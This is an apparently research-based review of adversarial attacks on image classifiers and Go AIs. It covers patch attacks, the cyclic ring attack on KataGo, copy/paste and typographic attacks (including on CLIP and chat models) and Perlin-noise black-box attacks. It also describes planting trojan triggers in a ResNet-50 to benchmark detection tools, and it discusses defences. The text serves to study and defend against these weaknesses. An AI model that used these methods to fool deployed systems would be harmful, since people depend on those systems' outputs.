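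Gu and colleagues proposed dividing the relevance scores by a constant to spread the weights more evenly. In the example above, halving the scores would reduce the sticker's share of the weight from 99% to 43%. This weakens the attack, but an attacker may be able to overcome it by raising the sticker's relevance score further.

More recent tests confirm that a small patch can make an undefended vision transformer mislabel most images. Zhou and colleagues attacked a version customised for PatchCURE, using 500 ImageNet pictures. It labelled 14.6% correctly with a 16-pixel patch and none with a 32-pixel patch. They didn't run the same attack on a convolutional network, so the result doesn't show which kind of network is more vulnerable.

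The difference between the architectures is clearer with a defence. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy was 8 to 9 points higher with the vision transformer than with the ResNet at every patch size in the comparison. The transformer was only about 2 points more accurate on unaltered pictures, so most of the gap comes from how well it copes with missing parts. Voting defences show a similar pattern. Zhou and colleagues list a version of smoothing with a vision transformer that reached 38.3% certified accuracy against 32-pixel patches, compared with 14.0% for Levine and Feizi's version with a ResNet, though the two systems also differ in other ways.

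Attention thus lets a visible sticker affect how the network processes the whole picture, but it also lets the network use the rest of the picture once a mask has covered the sticker. This doesn't show that recognising the arrangement of parts helps, because Xiang and colleagues used a ViT-B/16, a design that did poorly on Doshi and colleagues' visual anagrams. Models such as SigLIP, which did far better on the anagrams, might cope with masks better or worse.

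## Does recognising shape or the whole make a network harder to fool?

People rarely notice adversarial perturbations, and they rely on shape far more than most networks do. These two facts may be connected. If a network recognised an aeroplane by the outline of its wings, an attacker would have to change the outline visibly to fool it. Geirhos made this connection in an interview for The Register's *Object-recognition AI*. He said that networks attach labels to small, texture-like pieces of an image because these associations are the easiest to learn, and that adversarial examples point to the same problem.

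This reasoning has a gap, because shape bias measures which cue a network follows when shape and texture disagree, not how much a tiny change to the pixels can alter the shape it detects. People see almost the same outline when every pixel changes by a few brightness steps, but a network that relies on the outline could detect it with filters that the same change disrupts completely.

### Shape-biased networks under attack

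Geirhos told The Register that the ResNet-50 trained on stylised photographs was still susceptible to adversarial examples, despite its high shape bias and better resistance to most kinds of noise. He gave no figures, so it may have been somewhat harder to fool than an ordinary network.

Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, measured shape bias and adversarial robustness in 76 existing networks to see whether spatial frequency could explain them. Spatial frequency is the rate at which brightness alternates across a picture, so fur has a high frequency and a large soft shadow a low one. In a picture 224 pixels wide, one light–dark cycle spans 64 pixels at 3.5 cycles per image and 4 pixels at 56 cycles per image.

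To find out which frequencies an observer uses, they converted photographs to grey, cut the contrast to a fifth and added noise from one of seven frequency bands. They worked out how strong the noise in each band had to be to lower accuracy to 50%. If weak noise is enough, the observer depends on that band. A bell curve fitted to the seven results describes the observer's "channel", the range of frequencies it relies on.

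The 14 people in the study had a channel one octave wide, so its highest frequency was about double its lowest. The networks' channels ranged from 2.3 octaves for a vision transformer to almost 6 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Noise too coarse or too fine to affect a person therefore still disrupts a network. Networks with narrower channels had a higher shape bias. Width alone accounted for 29% of the variation in shape bias, while the width, centre and height of the curve together accounted for 51%.

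Subramanian and colleagues attacked all 76 networks and found no significant relation between the width of the channel and accuracy under attack. They used projected gradient descent, a step-by-step white-box attack that limits the change to each pixel. If shape bias protected networks, one might expect the narrow-channel networks to resist attacks better too.

This is weaker evidence than it looks against the idea that shape bias makes a network harder to fool. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.1, which on the usual scale from 0 to 1 is about 25 brightness steps, three times the common limit of 8. Most of the networks did so badly that the test could easily have missed a small benefit from shape bias. A weaker attack would have been a better test of whether shape bias helps.

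### Robust networks that don't see the whole

The connection can also be tested in reverse, by making a network robust and checking whether it gets better at recognising shape. In adversarial training, the program repeatedly attacks the current network and adjusts its weights so that the altered images get the right label. The 76 networks included ten copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the strength of these training attacks. As the strength increased, accuracy under attack rose steadily and accuracy on ordinary photographs gradually fell.

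Doshi and colleagues found that shape bias also rises as this training gets stronger, while the Configural Shape Score (CSS) stays about the same. So a network can learn to withstand perturbations without getting better at using the arrangement of parts.

A likely reason is that an attacker can easily alter fine texture, so the network learns to rely less on texture and more on contours. The training doesn't reward it for registering where the contours lie relative to one another. The loss of ordinary accuracy complicates the result slightly. A network must name both animals to score a pair, so poorer recognition in general could hide a small configural gain, but it is very unlikely to hide one as large as the difference between SigLIP and an ordinary vision transformer.

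#### Coarse patterns and human-like frequencies

Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2022) found another trait that robust networks share, a greater reliance on low frequencies. *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* examined many publicly available robust models, trained either on adversarial images or on photographs altered in other ways, and all of them had this trait. Blurring images before classification also helped against both adversarial attacks and common kinds of image damage.

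Blurring an image should weaken an adversarial perturbation if most of the perturbation's strength lies in the high frequencies, as earlier work cited by Subramanian and colleagues found. But an attacker who knows about the blur can calculate its effect and put the perturbation into coarser patterns that survive it, so the amount of protection depends on whether the attack was designed with the blur in mind.

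The width of the channel is more puzzling, because people have a narrow channel and resist perturbations, yet among the adversarially trained networks, those with wider channels were more robust. The three properties of the curve accounted for 66% of the variation in these networks' accuracy under attack. So adversarial training made the networks harder to fool while moving their channels further from the human one. The networks also gained shape bias as their channels widened, which is the reverse of the general pattern.

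Subramanian and colleagues suggested that narrowing a network's spatial-frequency channel to the human width might make it more robust, and called for experiments to test whether the relation was causal. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) reports a similar experiment. It started with neurally guided networks, which are trained to make their activity more like the brain's and are harder to fool than ordinary networks. To test whether the frequencies they rely on explain this robustness, the study trained other networks to favour particular frequencies without using brain data.

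Favouring the human channel made networks much easier to fool. Favouring only very coarse patterns, below 3.5 cycles per image, made them modestly harder to fool. The neurally guided networks relied more on both ranges, so the experimenters also tested favouring both together, and this again made networks easier to fool than an ordinary network. These results are strong evidence against the idea that human-like frequencies protect people. They are better evidence than the correlations because the experimenters changed which frequencies the networks favoured and then measured robustness.

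Preferring coarse patterns, as robust networks do, is also very different from recognising the whole. A robust network may use coarse information without using configural information, which is how the parts are arranged. A brown blur could be evidence for "bear" wherever it appears, and a bag-of-features model can count brown blurs. A line drawing consists almost entirely of fine detail, but a viewer may need the layout of the lines to see what it depicts.

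### Random noise is not an attacker

Networks with a high CSS do have one kind of robustness, to random noise. Across the 86 models that Doshi and colleagues tested, the CSS correlated at 0.81 with accuracy on images damaged by five types of random noise. The correlation for shape bias was 0.62, and the difference was statistically significant.

A network's resistance to noise is a poor guide to its resistance to attack, because random changes mostly cancel out. In the earlier example of a linear classifier, an attacker can turn "bicycle" into "unicycle" by changing every pixel value by only about a third of a brightness step. Random changes would typically have to be about 130 steps to have the same effect.

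If better training halves all the weights but leaves the gap between the two logits unchanged, both the noise the classifier can tolerate and the change an attacker needs to make will double. The classifier can then cope with almost any amount of noise, but the attacker still needs a change of less than one brightness step. In a deep network, robustness to noise and robustness to attacks may not even improve together, as Geirhos's shape-biased network suggests.

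The correlation also doesn't show that configural recognition improves resistance to noise. High scorers such as DINOv2 and SigLIP learnt from much larger image collections, which probably contain more grainy and badly compressed photographs. Training on these could make a model more resistant to noise, while something else in its training raised its CSS. Doshi and colleagues compared already-trained models, so they couldn't separate these possibilities.

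SigLIP and the ordinary ViT-B/16 would be a good pair to attack directly because they have similar designs and ImageNet accuracy but score very differently on the anagrams. If the same white-box attack needed a much larger perturbation to fool SigLIP, the case for configural recognition would be stronger, though the difference in training data could also explain the result. Training several copies of one network on the same pictures, with tasks that produce different CSS values, would rule out that explanation.

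Comparing convolutional networks with vision transformers is a poor way to test this, since a transformer can have access to the whole image and still get a low CSS. The results also conflict. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) cites five studies that found transformers modestly more robust to perturbations and other unusual images, and five that dispute this. The paper's own experiment compared the two designs in the board game Go, where one failure clearly involves the arrangement of parts.

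### A ring of stones

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 points. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and a player captures an enemy group by filling the last of them.

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time of these experiments, has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates each side's chance of winning. A search then looks ahead from the most promising moves. Visits measure the amount of search, and are roughly the number of positions KataGo considers per move. With about 500 visits, KataGo is already far stronger than any human player.

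Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacking program could run KataGo's network on any position but could not access its parameters. It first won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. After the team blocked this with a simple rule, further training produced a different attack that did not rely on early passing.

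In this cyclic attack, the attacker gets KataGo to surround one of the attacker's groups with a closed ring of stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo misjudges the danger and loses the ring. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move and 72% when it used 10 million. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, but the attacker loses to human amateurs.

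People can use the attack themselves. In *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, an online discussion that includes members of the team, participants report that Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, beat KataGo by hand while it used 100,000 visits per move. He also beat Leela Zero, another superhuman program, the same way. The attacking program won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against a third program, ELF OpenGo, though it had never trained against either.

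#### Why a ring might be hard to count

In the same discussion, David Wu, who created KataGo, proposed an explanation much like the argument about local features. KataGo's convolutional filters cover three by three points, so information about a group mostly travels from each stone to its neighbours, one step per layer. The network could count liberties by adding each stone's liberties to a running total that moves through the group in one direction.

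For a chain of stones with eight liberties, the total at the far end is eight, which is correct. But if the chain closes into a ring, there is no end where the count stops. The total would be 16 after a second trip round the ring and 24 after a third, so KataGo would rate a ring with few liberties as quite safe. To avoid this, the network would have to track which stones it had already counted.

Every short stretch of a ring looks like a stretch of an ordinary chain, so the mistake concerns a property of the whole group. Wu supported his explanation by editing positions that KataGo had misjudged. When he broke the ring but kept the group inside surrounded, the misjudgement went away. This is good evidence that the closed ring matters, but it doesn't show how the network counts. Wu was over 70% confident in the general idea.

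His explanation is that the filters are local and training examples are scarce. He estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in less than 0.1% of games, so a method that fails on them is hardly penalised in training. KataGo also isn't purely local. In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes adding a mechanism that collects information from the entire board within one layer. This made KataGo much stronger at Go but didn't prevent the attack, so whole-board information is evidently not enough to work out which stones form a ring.

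#### Replacing the convolutional network

If local filters were the main cause of the vulnerability, a transformer should be harder to fool, because attention lets any two points on the board exchange information directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that used a 16-layer vision transformer instead of a convolutional network and, like KataGo, learnt by playing against itself. They estimated that with 32,768 visits it played at the level of the best humans, which the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes as "just shy of superhuman". It won two of three games against professionals.

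The original attacker, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer when the latter used 512 visits. That win rate is low, but it is similar to the attacker's results against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, and a program that loses to amateurs should win almost no games against an opponent this strong. After further training against the transformer, the attacker won 78% of games, even though the transformer now used 65,536 visits. A human expert could also reproduce the attack.

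The table compares this with the results against KataGo, including versions trained on cyclic attacks. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a research summary by FAR.AI, the non-profit institute that did much of this work.

| Program under attack | Attacker | Visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | original | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | original | 10 million | 72% |
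| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | retrained | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more ring positions | retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | retrained | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | original | 512 | 2.5% |
| Vision transformer | retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

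The transformer had no special training on rings, so the 2022 version of KataGo is the fairest comparison. With 65,536 visits, that version would probably have lost between 72% and 97% of its games to the original attacker. The transformer lost 78%, which is within that range, so there is no sign that attention helped.

Tseng and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness, though they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid it. Their transformer had 563 days of training on a single graphics processor, compared with at least 15,000 for KataGo, so it was also a weaker player. But it misjudged rings even on a board of 11 by 11 points, where distances are short. They suspect that learning by self-play is a more likely cause, because an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it. This fits well with the second half of Wu's explanation,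 the shortage of examples.

#### Training on rings

Training on the missing examples helps, up to a point. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its practice games from positions that already contained rings, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. The resulting network never lost to the original attacker. But after further training, the attacker beat it with new versions of the ring, as the table shows.

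Tseng and colleagues also tried a more systematic defence, in which an attacker and a defender took turns to train against each other for nine rounds. The defender learnt to beat each attacker it had met, usually in more than 95% of games. But the ninth attacker, trained with about a quarter of the defender's computing power, won 42% of games against the final defender at 65,536 visits. The attackers' rings differed in size, position and what was inside them. People found all these variants about equally easy to defend against, but the networks had to learn them more or less one by one.

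This case supports the original hope more than the experiments on images do. A program that could recognise a ring of any size would presumably resist all these variants. However, it could still have other weaknesses. Another attacker beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits without using a ring. It tricked KataGo into giving away two stones in a short sequence where a rule against repeating positions, which rarely matters, prevented KataGo from recapturing. More search was a better defence against this trick than against rings.

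In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that nobody knows how to make a network reliable on all of them. People, he says, usually grasp the idea after a few examples. KataGo has since released its own transformer network. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement by a company that sells Go analysis, reports that it plays better and misreads complicated fights less often. That claim is about ordinary games, in which the transformer trained by Tseng and colleagues could also hold its own against professionals, even though it could be beaten by building a ring.

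## Does knowing which cues a classifier uses make it easier to fool?

Once researchers had described the ring attack on the Go program KataGo, people could use it to win without the attacking program. A description of an image classifier's weak spot might be just as useful to an attacker, but one who has the network's parameters doesn't need it, because a gradient search finds damaging pixel changes without revealing what they mean.

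Brendel and Bethge found that BagNet treats fingers on a greenish background as evidence of a tench. Someone who has a description like this, in human terms, can use it to choose an object to add to a picture to fool the network. Attackers can also benefit from cues that many networks share, even if nobody can say what the cues are, because an attack built on one network may then work on another that they can't inspect.

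The mimic octopus fools predators with a single cue, copying the banding of a sea snake but not its shape. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, found that a ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of a mimic octopus as a sea snake. In their main experiments, they looked for cues that people could use to fool a classifier in a similar way.

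### A bee, a traffic light and a fly

Ordinary adversarial patches look like coloured noise, so they reveal little about what a network has learnt. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues instead made patches with an image generator, a network that produces realistic pictures. They used a gradient search to adjust the generator's internal activity until its output, pasted into photographs, changed the ResNet-50's classification. Each patch had to work on many photographs and in many positions. The resulting patches, called feature-level adversaries, contain shapes and colours that a person can describe.

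The patches that made the network label bees as flies contained coloured balls. The researchers guessed that a traffic light would have the same effect, and pasted a photograph of one into a picture of a bee. The network's label changed from bee, with 55% confidence, to fly, with 97% confidence.

A copy/paste attack pastes one natural image into another to cause an error. Here it tests whether the description of the classifier's cues is right. A generated patch might work because of a fine pattern that people overlook, but a photograph of a traffic light is unlikely to contain the same pattern.

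The published examples are the most successful ones. For most of the attacks, the researchers tried up to ten natural images, then showed the six photographs, out of 50, in which the probability of the wrong class rose most. They gave average probabilities for those six only. This shows that the attack can work, but not how often. In one of the four attacks, they pasted bees into pictures of traffic lights to get the answer "fly". They don't claim this one is truly adversarial, since the picture does contain an insect.

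### Finding the objects automatically

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, measured the success rate with the program SNAFUE. For each pair of classes, it generates ten adversarial patches and searches 265,457 natural images for the ones that produce the most similar activity in the network. It leaves out any image for which the target class is among the network's top ten predictions. It then tests the 300 closest images and keeps the best ten.

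The researchers first attacked every ImageNet class, targeting the five classes the network most often confused with it. They then tried to make the network label clothing as things seen in traffic, such as fire engines and street signs.

| | Similar classes | Clothing to traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of classes | 5,000 | 100 |
| Natural images kept | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Images that worked on at least half the photographs | 6.9% | 0.1% |
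| Pairs with an image that worked on at least one photograph | 4,999 | 87 |

Almost any pair of classes therefore has some copy/paste attack, but few of these attacks are reliable. SNAFUE also found objects to paste for the attacks that people had designed earlier. On average, these objects made the classifier mislabel an extra 25% of bee images as flies and an extra 41% of Indian elephant images as African elephants.

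Many of the weaknesses found are easy to describe. A cat in the image made the network label envelopes as cartons, and a young child made it label tandems as tricycles. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell attribute these errors to biases in the training photographs. Other errors, such as treating parallel lines as evidence of a spatula, seem to come from how the network represents images.

If an attacker has access to the classifier's parameters, generated patches work much better than natural objects. In the most successful attack on clothing, pictures of orange circles got suits labelled as traffic lights 23% of the time, compared with 99% for the generated patches. An attacker who can run a gradient search has little reason to describe the cue in words, unless the added object must not look suspicious.

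Between similar classes, SNAFUE's finds, including the cats and children, worked no better than pieces of photographs of the target class itself. The researchers pasted in such pieces as a control, and 10.4% of them worked on at least half the photographs, compared with 6.9% of SNAFUE's finds. To get an envelope labelled "carton", an attacker would on average do at least as well with a piece of a carton as with a cat, but a cat would arouse less suspicion. Pasting in the target class fails when the classes are unrelated. When Casper, Nadeau and colleagues pasted in pictures of randomly chosen target classes, using smaller patches, the network gave those classes an average probability of only 0.24%.

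SNAFUE's success rates may be too high. ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per class, and the researchers used all 50 both to choose the best ten images and to score them. Each pasted image also covered about 15% of the photograph. Hiding part of an object might be enough to make the network choose a similar class, whatever the pasted image shows. A test with irrelevant objects of the same size would show how much of the success comes from hiding part of the object.

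### Is a pasted object more predictable when evidence is additive?

A classifier that only adds up evidence could mistake a bee for a fly when a traffic light is pasted into the picture, even though a traffic light looks nothing like a fly, so the mistake doesn't show that the classifier's cues interact. Suppose a picture of a bee has a logit of 10 for "bee" and 8 for "fly", and a traffic light adds 3 to "fly" in any picture. "Fly" then wins by 1. In a picture of a bus, where "fly" might start 15 points behind, the same 3 points wouldn't change the classification. This would explain why pasted objects work so much better between similar classes.

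Casper, Nadeau and colleagues found that the patches that make a classifier label bees as flies look different from those that make it label traffic lights as flies. This difference can also arise without interaction. An insect's body is evidence for both "bee" and "fly", so adding one does little to raise the "fly" score above the "bee" score, but much more to raise it above the "traffic light" score.

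An attacker could predict much of a pasted object's effect on BagNet. A 64-pixel object in a 224-pixel picture touches 100 of BagNet-17's 676 patches. Of these, 36 lie entirely inside the object, so their scores are the same wherever the object appears and whatever surrounds it. The other 64 straddle its edge, so their scores depend partly on the background. The attacker also has to allow for the evidence that the object hides and for the correct class's lead over the others, which differs from picture to picture.

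The relational bicycle classifier is much less predictable. It gives 3 points for a wheel at the end of a frame and none for a wheel anywhere else, so an attacker who knew only that wheels count towards "bicycle" would usually gain nothing by adding one. In principle, a pasted cue is easier to plan when the classifier adds up its evidence. But someone who knows the relation can still exploit a configural classifier, as human players do when they build rings against KataGo.

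No published experiment seems to test this directly. A good experiment would paste the same objects into many positions in the same photographs, and measure how much their effect on the logits of BagNet-33, ResNet-50 and SigLIP varies with position. The copy/paste experiments used ResNets, which lie between a pure bag of features and a network that depends strongly on layout.

### How often can people identify the cue?

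The attacks described so far began with a cue that a person or program had found. To measure how often searches for such cues succeed, researchers need to know in advance which cues should be found. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted twelve false associations, called trojans, in a ResNet-50 by changing the labels of a small share of its training images.

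Some triggers were pasted patches, such as a smiley that made the network label the image "bullfrog". Others were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which produced the label "cicada". The rest were styles applied to the whole image, such as the pattern of a jaguar's coat.

Nine tools then produced images meant to reveal each trigger, without access to any pictures that contained it. For each tool, 100 people looked at ten of its images and chose the trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the images from all the tools. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time. The table shows the average share of people who chose correctly for each type of trigger.

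| Images shown | Pasted patch | Object | Style | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial patches | 48% | 25% | 18% | 30% |
| Feature-level adversaries | 51% | 80% | 12% | 47% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 77% | 10% | 39% |
| All nine tools together | 58% | 81% | 8% | 49% |

The averages combine very different results for different triggers. With feature-level adversaries, 99% of people identified the sandwich but only 10% identified the strawberry patch. For styles, people did no better than guessing with most tools. Tools that look for small, separate objects are badly suited to finding a cue that covers the whole picture, so their failure to find one is only weak evidence that the network doesn't use it.

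Choosing from a list of options made the task easier than searching with no idea what to look for. Casper, Li and colleagues also suspect that some correct answers were accidental, because noisy images can happen to look more like one option than another. Planted associations tend to be strong, so naturally occurring ones may be harder to find. In a separate test, the researchers put the four patch triggers among SNAFUE's candidate images, and SNAFUE ranked only two of them in its top ten.

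The benchmark also tested 16 attribution tools, which highlight the parts of a picture that affected the answer. They had the advantage of working on pictures that contained the trigger, but most still had trouble locating it better than a simple edge detector. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the picture and measures how the answer changes, was consistently better.

A plausible description of a network's cues can therefore be wrong. An attacker who relies on it untested may waste the attempt, but one who can send pictures to the network can quickly check it by pasting the described object into a picture. The description is more dangerous to a defender who treats it as a complete list of weaknesses.

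### Written words as cues

An attacker hardly needs to search for a cue to fool a model trained on images and captions, because adding written words or symbols to a picture can be enough. CLIP, one such model, learns from many pictures that contain writing. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh and colleagues (2021) found units in CLIP that respond both to a thing and to its written name or symbol. One unit responds to both piggy banks and a row of dollar signs. According to OpenAI, CLIP's developer, adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog made the model label it a piggy bank. A handwritten note saying "iPod" made it label an apple an iPod, and The Decoder reports that the word "pizza" made it label a dog a pizza.

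Such typographic attacks are targeted, but the attacker needs neither the model's parameters nor trial queries, because the word for the wrong class is itself the cue. The attacks are also visible, and a person would read the note and still see an apple.

In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) tested the weakness on 1,162 photographs of objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. For comparison, they covered the writing with the note's own colour. Each model had to choose between the object and the written word, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Across 99 image-text models like CLIP, the word lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. The table shows some of these models, along with larger ones that answer questions in words.

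| Model | Blank note | Misleading word |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 (336 pixels) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| SigLIP, ViT-B/16 | 99.2% | 81.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The LLaVA models all use the CLIP image network in the first row, so the object must still be recoverable from that network's output. Larger language models are better at recovering it, but size doesn't always help. Gemma 3 scored 52.0% with 12 billion parameters and 58.1% with 4 billion. Scores also depend on training data, ranging from 68% to 92% across ten copies of the same vision transformer trained on different collections of images and captions.

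SigLIP did very well on the visual anagrams of Doshi and colleagues, yet it chose the written word for almost a fifth of the pictures. Letters are arrangements of strokes, and words are arrangements of letters, so a network that is sensitive to arrangement has what it needs to read the writing. That sensitivity doesn't ensure that the network gives the object more weight than the writing.

The newest general-purpose models in the table date from 2025 and already have successors, so the scores don't show how vulnerable current chatbots are. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) still found the weakness in five versions of CLIP. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which studies the attack on household robots, describes the weakness as persisting across model sizes. It also cites SceneTAP, a system that plans misleading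 text to suit its surroundings and that fooled leading models in physical scenes with text that looked natural to people.

### Cues that many networks share

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues tested whether their attack transfers between networks by creating patches against seven networks at once, including AlexNet, VGG-19 and a vision transformer, and then trying them on an ordinary ResNet-50. Many patches failed, but a sizeable fraction made the ResNet-50 give the chosen class an average probability above 10%. The test was demanding because each patch had to produce one particular class on any photograph without looking like that class. However, two of the seven networks were adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, so the patches had been created partly against the target's own architecture.

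Transfer of this kind requires the parameters of some network but no explanation of why the attack works. Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, used neither. They had noticed that perturbations designed to fool a network on many different pictures often contain bands and ripples, so they attacked networks with similar patterns that computer graphics generates from formulas, known as procedural noise. Perlin noise, the more effective of the two types they tested, has only four settings in their version.

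Researchers added noise patterns to 5,000 ImageNet photographs, changing each pixel value by up to 16 brightness steps. With one Perlin pattern added, VGG-19 misclassified 87% of the pictures, ResNet-50 77%, and Inception v3, another convolutional network, 73%. Without noise, they misclassified 22–29%. Patterns that worked well on one network tended to work well on the others, with correlations of at least 0.80.

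Perlin noise has few settings, so it is also quick to search for a pattern that works on a particular picture. The table compares it with a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs. Both attacks were tested on Inception v3 with the same maximum change per pixel. The average number of queries includes only successful attacks.

| Attack | Maximum queries | Average queries | Success rate |
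|---|---|---|---|
| Perlin noise, random settings | 1,000 | 36 | 91.6% |
| Perlin noise, guided search | 100 | 7 | 91.6% |
| Perlin noise, guided search | 1,000 | 8 | 92.8% |
| Gradient estimation | 100 | 29 | 36.7% |
| Gradient estimation | 1,000 | 224 | 73.6% |
| Gradient estimation | 10,000 | 888 | 96.9% |

Knowing what kind of pattern fools a classifier helps most when the attacker can query it only a few times. With thousands of queries, gradient estimation works better, because it can produce perturbations that a pattern with only four settings can't match. A white-box attack doesn't need queries.

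Procedural noise has other drawbacks. Its limit of 16 steps is twice the usual 8, and Co and colleagues note that coarse patterns are easier to see than fine ones at the same limit. The attacker also has little control over the wrong answer. For more than 80% of the patterns, no single class accounted for more than about a tenth of the results. The exceptions included a striped pattern, for which 38% of successful attacks produced the label "window screen".

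It is less clear which cue the noise imitates. Co and colleagues attribute its effect to the networks' sensitivity to low-level features, the stripes and edges that early layers detect. They don't think a bias towards texture fully explains why such small changes matter. They also attacked YOLO v3, a network that locates objects as well as naming them, and three-quarters of the Perlin patterns at least halved its average precision. They take this as evidence against texture bias as the explanation, but a network can locate an object and still identify it by its texture.

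The main evidence that the attack exploits low-level features is that the noise resembles the patterns early layers respond to. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't alter those layers to see whether the attack stopped working. They also didn't test vision transformers. The success rates are valid whichever explanation is right, and an attacker can use the patterns without knowing why they work.

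### What defenders can do with the same knowledge

Defenders usually have the network's parameters and training data, so they can repair a weakness as well as find it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020), a survey, describes using knowledge of a network's features to produce examples for adversarial training and to detect weaknesses. If a cat in the picture makes a network label an envelope as a carton, its developers could add photographs of cats without boxes to the training data.

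Casper, Nadeau and colleagues tried adversarial training with their own attacks. For each of five pairs of similar classes, such as lions and tigers, they trained the network on 1,024 images. Half of the images were altered, split equally between the two classes so that a patch wouldn't reveal the class. Accuracy rose by 42 percentage points on average, and by 60 for patches. The gain is promising, but choosing between two classes is much easier than choosing among a thousand, and the test used the same kind of attack as the training.

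Defenders can counter typographic attacks by intervening in the network without retraining it. *Dyslexify* (2025) locates the parts of CLIP responsible for its sensitivity to text and suppresses them. Liu and colleagues do the same with attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention in a transformer. They report improvements of up to 46.9% under attack, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by up to 1%. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) applies a similar method to the image networks inside several larger models. Those models then answered questions about pictures with misleading text much more accurately.

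General accuracy may not capture all the harm done by suppressing text. A driving system, for example, can't ignore writing because it has to read road signs. Westerhoff and colleagues found that larger language models made the combined systems both less vulnerable to misleading words and better at understanding text. This suggests that a model can learn to read text without confusing it with the object beside it, which would be better than suppressing it.

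Repairing known weaknesses doesn't protect against cues that the defender hasn't considered. Co and colleagues attacked one network that had been adversarially trained against gradient-based attacks. By choosing from 1,000 Perlin patterns for each picture, they could still cause an error on 79% of the pictures, compared with 87% for the same design without that training. Coarser patterns worked best against the trained network, perhaps because the attacks used in training were mostly fine patterns. The researchers recommended defences that make a network less sensitive to small changes in general. *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense* (2021) reported even more effective noise patterns and noted that almost nobody had studied how to defend against them.
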